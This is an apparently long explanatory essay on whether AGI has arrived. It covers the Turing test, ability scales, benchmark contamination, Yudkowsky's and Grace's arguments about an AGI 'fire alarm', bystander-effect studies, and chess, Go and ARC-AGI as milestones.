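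A narrower and more useful version of the objection is that a language model may have already read the answers, which an examiner can usually rule out for a student. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes train on material very similar to a test, and they recommend rewording the questions or setting similar but distinct ones. If the score then falls sharply, the model had probably memorised answers. If the score holds up, memorisation becomes a much less plausible explanation, even though the model is still predicting tokens.

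Philosophers on Leiter's blog debated a related claim, that language models only interpolate, or fill gaps between their training examples. One contributor agreed but said that most human work, including science, is also interpolation. Another replied that interpolation is hard to distinguish from extrapolation, because almost any new input to such a large network lies outside its training examples in some respect, and nobody can say exactly what the training data covered. Neither view gives a clear reason to reject the Comment.

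### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

The AAAI also surveyed AI researchers for its report, published in March 2025, the same month Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test. TechSpot reported that 76% of the 475 respondents thought adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

The survey asked about the route to AGI, not whether it had arrived, but someone who doubted that larger versions of the 2025 models would be AGI presumably didn't think the existing ones were. The survey is better evidence about academics than about the companies that build the models, since 67% of respondents were academic and 19% corporate, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The 76% may also come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose their topics, and only 31% answered the questions on embodiment.

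The experts who wrote the report gave more specific reasons for doubt. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses that they identified:

- long-term planning
- continual learning
- memory of particular events
- reasoning about causes
- interaction with the physical world

None of these would have shown up in a five-minute chat about the interrogator's day, so a pass in March 2025 was compatible with all of them. Researchers who accepted the result and still doubted that AGI was near were being consistent.

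### Ten abilities scored separately

Hendrycks and his co-authors published their scale in October 2025, after the San Diego result and before the Comment. The table gives their scores out of 10 for each of the ten abilities, and GPT-5's main gaps.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Current affairs and popular culture |
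| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | Finding hidden rules from examples or feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 | Made-up facts, some kinds of fluency |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning and scanning |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm and music |
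| Speed | 3 | 3 | Reaction times, pointing and comparisons |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

The Comment's evidence comes mostly from the top four rows, where GPT-5 scored 36 points out of 40. It scored 21 out of 60 on the other six, and the three kinds of memory account for 22 of the 43 points it missed overall. GPT-5 could therefore seem close to human level or far from it, depending on whether an observer looked only at examinations and conversation or only at memory, perception and speed.

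GPT-5 scored a little over half on the scale that Hendrycks and his co-authors drew up, and it also passed the fifteen-minute San Diego test. In 2023, before that scale existed, Microsoft researchers saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 because it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. But GPT-4 earned no points on the scale for reasoning about new problems.

Chen and his co-authors could object to the scale in several ways. A total of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every ability on the list, and many educated adults would lose points for rhythm or mental folding. The equal weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. The Comment also treats speed as a product of intelligence, not part of its definition, while the scale gives it a tenth of the points. But removing speed would raise GPT-5's score only to 54 out of 90, or 60%,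 and its zero for storing memories would fall short of a human result under any weighting.

### What has changed since a model passed

GPT-4.5 has no published score on the scale, but it came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and other tests from early 2025 show what models could not do then. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, OpenAI's o1 had the top score at the exam's launch, 8.3%. By 12 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%.

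Human experts score about 90%, but only on questions in their own fields. No person is an expert in all of them, so Gemini probably did better on the whole exam than any individual would, while still doing worse than a specialist in most subjects. Whether this counts as human-level depends on whether the standard is one person or a specialist in each subject. The Comment uses one person, and by that standard the gap in academic knowledge had closed by early 2026.

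Reasoning about new problems has also improved. GPT-5 scored zero for working out an unstated rule from feedback, but on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, the best score verified by the ARC Prize Foundation rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. Long-term planning, the first weakness listed in the AAAI report, is now less clearly a weakness because agents can carry out long tasks.

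These results call for some caution. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that models improved rapidly during 2025 but that the reliability of benchmarks is increasingly in question. High scores are also easiest to get on the tasks that developers choose to work on. One contributor to the Leiter discussion described a test in which models drew a convincing possum but attached the labels to the wrong body parts. Another thought this was only an engineering problem, which companies would probably solve within one to three years of making vision a priority.

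Memory is the hardest gap to judge. A model can now appear to remember a project because it can read a very long text at once, or because software looks up old notes and adds them to the prompt. Hendrycks and his co-authors call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task requires weeks of accumulated context, and that looking up a document is no substitute for learning from experience.

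An employer might not care about the difference if an agent that reads its notes every morning does the job well, as a person with amnesia might with a good notebook. The difference matters when the work depends on things nobody thought to write down, such as which customer is easily offended or which shortcut failed last month.

Hendrycks and his co-authors predicted in October 2025 that no system was likely to reach 100% within a year. In August 2026 their website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there was no newer total to check the prediction against. Existing tests suggest that the gaps in academic knowledge, reasoning and planning have narrowed a great deal since GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test. They provide much less evidence that a model can learn from a week at work and retain what it learned the week after.

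## The argument that AGI will have no fire alarm

The *Nature* Comment convinced only some readers, although all of them could see the same test results. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted such disputes in his 2017 essay on fire alarms, arguing that people would keep disagreeing about how near AGI was until somebody built it. His argument begins with an experiment in which students sat in a room filling with smoke.

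### The smoke experiment

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, studied whether company makes people slower to react to a possible emergency. The two social psychologists had students fill in a questionnaire, then piped what looked like smoke into the room through a vent. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Bystander Apathy* summarises the results:

- When a student was alone, 75% reported the smoke.
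- When three students sat together and none of them knew about the experiment, somebody reported it in 38% of groups (three out of eight).
- When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

The result for the groups of three matters most, because nobody in them had been told to stay calm. If each member had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored the others, at least one person would report it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Only one of the 24 students in these groups reported it in the first four minutes, before the room became unpleasant.

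The experiment included only eight groups. If each group had been as likely to report the smoke as a lone student, there would still have been about a 3% chance that three or fewer of them reported it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the students influenced one another, but weaker evidence that a group of three is less likely to raise the alarm than one person.

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, meaning that each student tried to look calm while watching the others for signs of worry. A psychology textbook from Central New Mexico Community College adds that people in this position assume the others know something they don't.

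It is less clear whether the students were hiding their fear or had stopped feeling it. Yudkowsky emphasises embarrassment. Katja Grace (2021), in a reply to his essay, notes that Latané and Darley preferred the explanation that relaxed companions make people less likely to see the smoke as dangerous. Students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. But as Grace says, someone who doesn't want to look scared may also talk themselves into a harmless explanation.

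Embarrassment cannot fully explain why bystanders fail to act. In a related experiment, Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, let students overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Each student sat alone, so nobody could see whether they reacted, but those who believed others could also hear the seizure were slower to report it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, because each person leaves it to someone else to help.

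Common knowledge would do little to reduce diffusion of responsibility. If everyone knows that everyone has heard the alarm, each person can be even more confident that somebody else has called the fire brigade. An alarm would also have to make clear who is responsible for acting.

### How the finding has held up

Most later research is about the wider bystander effect, people's tendency to help less when others are present. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida, which found that people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people who were alone helped, compared with less than 53% of people in groups. A 2011 review by other researchers covered 105 studies, and *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident*, a 2022 virtual reality study, cites it as support for the effect of group size.

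The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video footage of real conflicts in several countries, in which somebody usually intervened, and was more likely to do so in busier places. This can be true even if each person is less likely to help when others are present. If a lone bystander helps 75% of the time and each of five bystanders independently helps 40% of the time, the chance that at least one of the five helps is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

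Yudkowsky worries that society as a whole will fail to respond, as the groups of three did. The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence that each person becomes less willing to act. A filmed rerun of the smoke experiment had a result in the same direction as the original. Dominic Abrams, the professor who appears in the film, told Grace that its participants were real and that, as he remembered it, people were always slower when others were present, even if none of them were actors. But his team never wrote up the results.

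### Why an alarm works, and why AGI would not have one

Yudkowsky's argument has five steps:

1. People often fail to act on an ambiguous danger because they are afraid of looking foolish, although they think they are merely uncertain about the danger.
2. A fire alarm solves this by making it common knowledge that leaving is socially acceptable.
3. People will be able to dispute every sign of AGI short of AGI itself.
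4. So no earlier sign will make it common knowledge that acting is acceptable.
5. Anyone who waits for such a sign will wait until it is too late to help much.

He supports the first two steps by comparing a fire alarm with smoke. He couldn't remember any fire alarm that had signaled a real fire, so he considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. If people stayed in their seats because they doubted there was a fire, an alarm should be less likely than smoke to make them leave. He thinks it is more likely to, because nobody loses face by obeying an alarm.

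The third step depends partly on what he calls adverse selection. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires. The first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so each success is partly a discovery that the task was easier than it looked. A sceptic could say this about Deep Blue's win at chess, AlphaGo's at Go, and any later success.

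He also looked at what leading AI scientists had said would convince them that AGI was close. By his account, they were waiting until they could see how to build it with their current tools, until their own work stopped feeling difficult, or until an AI seemed impressively smart in conversation. He thought all of these signs would come too late to be useful, and described the last as the AI "actually being an AGI already".

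The argument is weakest between its third and fourth steps. Yudkowsky himself says a fire alarm works even though it is poor evidence of a fire, so an arguable sign could serve as an alarm if people had agreed beforehand to act on it. He answers that nobody had proposed such a sign along with a convincing estimate of the time left and a list of projects that should wait until the sign appeared. He expected that if someone did, the next person to try would propose something completely different. That may have been true in 2017, but people could still come to agree on a sign.

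### Why experts might not see AGI coming

Much of the essay is about how poorly people predict new technology. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% sure uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first self-sustaining one.

Yudkowsky accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. He argues that not knowing how to build something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. If so, experts are about as likely to say "fifty years" in either case, and their saying it is weak evidence for either (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Two famous mistakes are not enough to establish this. A fair test would count every technology whose developers made a forecast, including those they expected soon but never built.

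The next claim is that when a technology arrives depends on what the most knowledgeable people know, while almost everyone else estimates the timing from their own knowledge. Three months before his reactor ran, Fermi no longer had doubts, because he was following all the work and could see how to build it. An outsider might have thought a reactor was decades away when one was already running in a squash court at the University of Chicago. This suggests that insiders get a warning, but it is short and they may keep it secret.

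Improving tools also make old problems easier. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it took before one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole research community could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. Experts at the frontier always work on whatever is still hard with the latest tools, so their work will feel hard until AGI arrives, and its difficulty cannot serve as a warning.

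His last piece of evidence comes from a conference where a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, one panellist named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another predicted that scores on Winograd schemas, then between 50% and 60%, would not reach 80% or 90%. Within months a new method reached about 70%, so the prediction still held but looked less safe.

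The panel's hesitation is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. Someone can be confident that AGI is more than two years away without knowing which of a hundred lesser feats will take three years. His criticism of precise dates is stronger. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers expected machines to be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people in 44 years, but to be able to take over every *occupation* in 121 years. The two questions mean nearly the same thing. However, the people asked about occupations had first given dates for several individual jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later.

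Even a good forecaster could be in the same position until the end. Suppose somebody rolls a twenty-sided die once a year and AGI arrives on the first 1. The expected wait is 20 years at the start, and it is still 20 years after a decade without a 1, or just before the 1 comes up. The forecaster has made no mistake. If preparing takes ten years, the chance that AGI arrives before the preparations are finished is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, in whatever year they begin. Waiting another year delays the preparations without providing any new information.

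But research, unlike a die, leaves traces. Sarah Constantin, who was working on applications of AI and expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, replied to him on this point. She agreed that AGI would probably have no fire alarm, and that a secret laboratory might already have a powerful AI that never appeared in published work. But she thought his argument was not probabilistic enough, because finding no evidence of such an AI is still weak evidence that none exists.

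To put her reply in numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is close, a 70% chance that visible signs would have appeared by now if it were, and a 30% chance if it were not. Seeing no signs then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, which lowers the 10% to about 5%. If the leading project were so secretive that signs were equally likely either way, the ratio would be 1 and the 10% would not change. Constantin and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about how much a project nearing AGI would reveal. By the same reasoning, anyone who took comfort from the lack of signs has to become more worried when they appear.

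### From no clear sign to acting now

The absence of an alarm isn't by itself a reason to act. There is no alarm for an alien invasion either, and few people think they should prepare for one. Yudkowsky needs separate arguments that AGI deserves attention now and that there is something useful to do.

Yudkowsky argues against waiting to prepare with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky says anyone who wanted to wait ought to have a schedule showing which preparations should start when. In reply to people who doubt that anything can be done yet, he points to three published research agendas on making AI safe, and tells them to spend two hours trying to think of something before concluding that nothing can be done.

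He also doubts that people who put the problem off will ever stop doing so. When his institute was short of money, people who had planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He expects institutions to be no better, and calls this the law of continued failure. In his example, a country careless enough to protect bank accounts with a nine-digit number won't suddenly become competent when thieves publish a hundred million of those numbers.

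| Claim | Does it support "no clear sign"? | Does it support "act now"? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors misjudged their own inventions | Yes, because even experts can miss the signs | Only indirectly, since AGI may be nearer than it looks |
| Timing depends on the best-informed project | Yes, for everyone outside that project | Only indirectly, for the same reason |
| Tools improve | Yes, because frontier work always feels hard | It removes one reason for waiting |
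| Experts could hardly name what would be impossible in two years | Weakly | It weakens confident claims that AGI is far away |
| A danger thirty years away deserves preparation | No | Yes, if useful work exists |
| People who say "later" tend to repeat it | No | Yes |
| Careless institutions also mishandle warnings | No, since they could mishandle a clear sign | Yes |

The case for acting now would hold even if AGI had a perfect fire alarm. If preparation takes twenty years and the alarm gives five years' notice, people still have to start before it rings. But someone who agrees that there will be no clear sign might still decline to act because they think AGI is harmless or that early work would be wasted.

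Yudkowsky suggests that readers check their own motives by imagining that everyone on Earth believed AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years and agreed on the right thing to do about it. If they would then feel comfortable acting, something other than the date is making them hesitate now.

### Grace's reply

Grace agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay and takes no view on whether AGI will have an alarm. She objects that the kind of alarm he describes hardly exists, even for fires, and that people usually escape danger without one.

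Grace's examples show that a ringing fire alarm doesn't reliably get a group to act. In the filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a smoke alarm was ringing as well. The person who was alone got up to investigate, while those sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited to be told what to do, but left quickly when a person in a fire warden's vest told them to go. Grace also collected posts from people who were ignoring alarms in an airport, a hospital and a subway station, though some of those alarms may have been drills. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester had been in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals although they could hear the alarms. Grace isn't sure how well supported that account is.

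She thinks real alarms help in several other ways:

- They wake people who are asleep or alert people who are too far away to notice the fire.
- They make a noise that is unpleasant to stay near.
- They have an authority behind them, such as a school or the fire brigade, so leaving is obedience and not a sign of fear.
- They give a cautious person something to point to other than their own judgment.

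People can have some justification for worrying about AI without a major public event. In 2021, they could already point to GPT-3, or to a survey Grace helped run in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Either is easier to defend as a reason for worry than a personal feeling that AI is frightening.

Grace also doubts that alarms create common knowledge at all. If people sometimes stay put when the bell rings, no one who hears it can be certain that the others think leaving is acceptable. But certainty is too strict a standard for everyday life. A person deciding whether to stand up only needs to think the others will probably understand, and a bell can be enough for that.

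Grace describes people gradually comparing impressions rather than responding to a single alarm. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. The worry grows if others take it seriously and fades if they joke about it. The first person to leave the building stakes their reputation on there being a fire, which makes it easier for the next person to follow.

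Such a process can stall. Suppose ten people in a room each wait to see a different number of others leave before leaving themselves. The first will go alone, the second needs to see one person leave, the third needs to see two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to see nine. All ten leave. But if the second person needs to see two people leave instead of one, only the first leaves. A slight change in one person's willingness to leave can therefore determine whether everyone does, which supports Grace's emphasis on people who speak early but makes her process look less dependable.

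She is also unsure that fear of looking afraid is the main problem. Many people would find it just as hard to leave a room of strangers because hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window, or to wear a cape in public. Grace uses a friend's word, "groupstruck", for people who are held back in this way by the presence of others. If people mainly dislike standing out, the same pressure could push them toward worrying about AI once that worry became normal. A calm group may also be right, since three people who all doubt that the smoke means danger have more evidence between them than one person has alone.

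As concern spreads, people also form sides, and each side rewards its members for agreeing. A 2008 bystander study described by Barleben and O'Mahony gives some support to this. Women in the study said they were more likely to intervene in an attack when with other women, but less likely when with men. Sides make it easier for a worried person to find allies, but Grace expects them to make it harder for everyone to agree in the end.

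### How people came to worry about other risks

Grace tests her account against six risks that people have taken seriously, and finds no clear alarm for any of them.

| Risk | Nearest thing to an alarm | How concern grew |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Many candidates, including fires in California and Greta Thunberg's speeches | Gradually, and mostly on one side of politics |
| Ozone depletion | A 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences | A few worried people investigated first, and several countries restricted the chemicals responsible after the report |
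| Recombinant DNA | The Asilomar conference of 1975 | A few scientists raised doubts about certain experiments while others opposed them until the end |
| Covid | None that everyone accepted | In waves, with great differences between people |
| Nuclear weapons | The bombing of Hiroshima | Suddenly, but Japan had not surrendered when the US bombed Nagasaki three days later |
| AI, as of 2021 | None | Gradually, until many researchers saw a serious risk |

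Grace says she knows little about some of these cases. Her selection also weakens them as evidence, because she picked risks that people did come to worry about and so left out any that everyone ignored until it was too late. The list does show that people can act on disputed evidence. The ozone and DNA cases are the most encouraging, because in both a small group raised the concern and others took precautions before a disaster. Hiroshima comes closest to an event that everyone understood at once, but it fits Yudkowsky's view better than hers, because the clear sign was the weapon itself.

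One reader replied to Grace that the lack of an alarm could be a serious loss even if most risks don't have one. The reader argued that creating common knowledge takes money and effort, so ways of doing it won't exist unless somebody pays for them. The reader gave Covid, global warming, the Challenger space shuttle and the Chernobyl reactor as examples of what happens without them.

These examples show that gradual concern is often too slow or too weak, but not all of them show that an alarm was missing. The night before Challenger broke apart, engineers warned against launching it, and managers overruled them. Too few people with the power to stop the launch were willing to use it. A public alarm would have helped only if it had come with that power.

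Grace concedes much of this. She writes that the usual process isn't obviously up to the challenge, and in a footnote she suspects that people will finally act together on AI too late. She still rejects the inference from "there will never be an alarm" to "act as though the building is on fire". A person who had good reasons for doing nothing still has them after learning that there will be no alarm. She wants people to correct for social pressure in their own judgment, voice slightly embarrassing worries, and respond to other people's worries with curiosity instead of laughter.

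Grace also points out that people design fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should set off the bell, and that others make the rule that everyone must leave. Whoever wrote the rule did so when there was no fire, so nobody could accuse them of panicking. Grace suggests doing the same for AI by choosing measurable signs and getting authorities to agree beforehand on what to do when they appear. Her proposal relies on the gap in Yudkowsky's argument, because a sign that people have agreed on in advance doesn't have to be beyond dispute.

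### What each view predicts

Yudkowsky predicts that after every milestone short of AGI, respected researchers will deny that it shows AGI is near. He allows that concern may grow, and that very late on it may become acceptable to say AGI is 15 or even 10 years away. But he expects prominent lab heads to keep dismissing the danger, and people who want to act to keep feeling that they might be too early. If the public panics, he thinks it will be for bad reasons and at a time unrelated to how close AGI is.

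If Grace is right, concern and action should rise gradually, without any single event causing the rise. As evidence accumulates, a few people will probably risk their reputations, and others will then find it easier to follow them. The timing should be at least loosely related to the real danger.

Disagreement among experts after a milestone is consistent with both views, so it can't show which is right. Yudkowsky would be refuted if an event short of AGI led nearly all leading researchers to agree that AGI was close and to act without fear of ridicule. It would count heavily against Grace if the evidence strengthened for years and concern did not rise, or if concern rose but led only to talk. Testing Grace's view therefore means checking whether companies delay products or governments pass binding laws, as well as what people tell pollsters. If such steps followed the evidence while experts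 were still arguing, Grace would be right that people could manage without a fire alarm, even though Yudkowsky was right that there would be none.

Progress in conversational AI has already provided a partial test of this argument. In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined that shortly before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could hold "a truly sensible conversation with a human". GPT-5 could do this well enough to pass for a person, yet it fell well short of AGI on the scale that Hendrycks and his co-authors drew up. At least by that measure, an AI that seemed smart in conversation arrived earlier relative to AGI than Yudkowsky had supposed. He was right that researchers would disagree about what its arrival meant.

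## Chess, Go and ARC-AGI as signs of general intelligence

Researchers have more than once said that only a generally intelligent machine could do a certain task, then withdrawn the claim when a machine did it. This happened with chess in 1997 and Go in 2016, and it may now be happening with ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games designed to be hard for narrow programs. Sceptics say that each task turned out to be easier than it looked. Their critics reply that sceptics would say this about any task. Knowing how the machine did the task helps in judging who is right in a given case.

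### Chess and Deep Blue

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Good players plan ahead, recognise patterns and judge positions they have never seen before. A machine could not do without these skills by working through every possible game, of which Claude Shannon estimated there are about 10<sup>120</sup>.

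In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He suggested that a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry instead.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match, having lost to him 4–2 the year before. It searched through its legal moves, the opponent's replies and its own answers to those, usually to a depth of about twelve moves, counting both sides. It scored the final positions with a formula that combined about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, then worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move. Its 480 special-purpose chips let it examine up to 200 million positions a second. Grandmasters helped IBM's engineers tune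 the formula and prepare a library of openings.

Almost none of this was useful for anything else. The chips could only generate and score chess positions, and the formula contained only chess knowledge. Searching ahead is a general idea, but it works well only when there are few enough moves to consider and somebody can write a quick formula for judging the result. Go meets neither condition. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Nobody had written a good formula for judging a Go position either.

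Hofstadter had expected a champion chess program to be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue could only play chess. When it won a single game in its 1996 match against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but thought a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

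John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", criticized the way people had pursued computer chess. In a 1997 article in *Science*, he compared it to a version of genetics in which scientists had spent decades breeding fruit flies to race. He argued that the prestige of winning had led programmers to build faster machines instead of studying how people play well while considering so few moves.

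### Go and AlphaGo

After Kasparov's defeat, Go became the game that computers supposedly could not master. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at it. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, guessed it would take ten years, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom got about the same figure by extrapolating the programs' yearly improvement.

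In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, 4–1. This was 19 years after Hut's forecast and about two years after the other two forecasts.

AlphaGo also searched ahead, but two neural networks made the search manageable. The first learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against versions of itself. The search used this network to choose which moves to consider. The second learned to estimate who would win from a given position, replacing a handwritten formula. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Nature* that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in an earlier match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

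This method did carry over to other games. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which used the same algorithm to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting from the rules and using no human games. It still needed a perfect simulation of the game, a clear winner and millions of practice games, conditions that few jobs provide.

Yudkowsky thought Deep Blue's victory had mostly shown that a computer could win at chess without general techniques, whereas AlphaGo's suggested that existing techniques were more general than he had expected. But he didn't know whether a machine Go champion was a sign that AGI would arrive within ten years, and he thought nobody else did either.

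Those ten years ended in March 2026. In February, Chen and his co-authors had claimed in *Nature* that AGI already existed. In March, ARC-AGI-3 came out, and the best language models scored under 1% on it. So even in hindsight, people disagree about whether AlphaGo was a ten-year warning.

### Whether AlphaGo prompted China's AI plan

AlphaGo may have had a more definite effect on the Chinese government. In July 2017 China's State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's Chinese operations, calls AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that prompted the United States to join a space race. He writes that more than 280 million people in China watched the match against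 Lee Sedol.

The timing fits, as AlphaGo also beat China's Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told the *New York Times* that year that Lee Sedol's defeat had profoundly affected Chinese politicians.

But the Chinese government had already listed AI among eleven priority areas in its "Internet Plus" guidelines of July 2015, eight months before the games in Seoul. The White House reports on AI in October 2016 gave Chinese planners another reason to act. Ke Jie's defeat can hardly have started work on the national plan, which came out only two months later. Kai-Fu Lee invests in Chinese AI companies, so he has some interest in a dramatic account of their origins.

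AlphaGo most likely made an existing policy larger and more urgent. If so, it is a rare case of a milestone helping to move a government to act within about sixteen months. The plan mentioned safety and ethics, but its main purpose was to develop AI faster, which is the opposite of what people who want a fire alarm hope for.

### The selection argument in numbers

The adverse selection Yudkowsky describes can make early successes misleading even when experts are mostly right about which tasks require general intelligence. Suppose researchers list 100 tasks that seem to require it and are right about 90 of them. The other ten have shortcuts that nobody has noticed. Before AGI exists, machines can do only those ten, so every early success will be on a task the researchers misjudged. The same thing happens at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's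 value.

The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near, and a 90% chance that a machine would have reached a certain milestone if it is. The remaining number to estimate is the chance, *p*, that a machine would have reached the milestone even if AGI is not near. By Bayes' rule, the probability that AGI is near after the milestone is:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *p*)

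If *p* is 10%, the answer is 50%. The milestone has a likelihood ratio of 9, and the forecaster should be much more worried than before. If a narrow method raises *p* to 60%, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the answer to 14%.

Before 1996, a forecaster who shared Hofstadter's view might have set *p* at 10%. Anyone who later studied how Deep Blue worked could see that narrow methods had always been a possible way to win at chess, and that faster chips would probably have made them good enough whether or not AGI was near. The machine's design was therefore more informative than the result of the match.

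The argument that a machine can succeed through shortcuts, without general intelligence, is weaker when one system does many different things. A shortcut for chess doesn't help with translation or law exams, so a machine that did all three by shortcuts would need a different one for each. The argument is also weaker when the method is general, as AlphaGo's partly was.

### When sceptics are moving the goalposts

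People often accuse sceptics who reason this way of moving the goalposts, the "AI effect" that Gonçalves described. Hofstadter himself quoted a version of it in 1979, the computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. If a sceptic sets *p* to 60% after every success, no milestone will ever change their mind much.

Whether the complaint is fair depends partly on what the critic believed before the machine succeeded, because an unsolved task is also evidence. If *p* is 10% and no machine has reached the milestone, the probability that AGI is near drops from 10% to about 1%. If *p* is 60%, it drops only to about 3%. A critic who lowered the probability to 1% while the task was unsolved was assuming a *p* of 10%, and should raise the probability that AGI is near to 50% when a machine succeeds. Changing *p* afterwards is reasonable only if the critic has learned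 something about the method that others can check, as people did with Deep Blue.

Small updates also add up. Five independent milestones, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, would raise a forecaster's probability from 10% to about 46%, though milestones are seldom independent.

On this standard, Hofstadter's change of mind about chess was justified, because he could point to the way Deep Blue won. The same response to AlphaZero would have been much harder to justify, since its method did transfer to other games. A critic could still object that board games, unlike the world, have exact rules and clear winners. That is a good reason to choose a different kind of test, and François Chollet had designed one by 2019.

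### How ARC-AGI tries to rule out shortcuts

Chollet wanted a test on which practice would help as little as possible. His 2019 paper defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unknown tasks, according to *ARC-AGI*, a page by ARC Prize, the non-profit that now runs the test. By this definition, Deep Blue's skill at chess is not evidence of its intelligence, because its engineers supplied the skill.

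Each task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, for example, the largest shape might turn red while the others disappear. Most people see the rule in seconds. The puzzles need only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, but a program can't prepare by memorising the answers, because each puzzle has a different rule and the ones used for official scores are not public.

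Language models did badly on ARC-AGI for years, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. In The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*, Chollet describes them as systems that memorise millions of patterns and fail on anything new.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in o3's training data. Chollet considered the result a breakthrough but said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He said people would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to invent tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

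ARC-AGI-2 was released in March 2025 to try to show that such tasks still existed. Its puzzles had the same format but often combined several rules, and people without training could solve all of them. The best public models scored about 3% in the spring of 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, and by November ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

ARC Prize also runs a contest in which teams submit programs that work offline on limited hardware. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, says four teams exceeded 85%, the score required for the grand prize.

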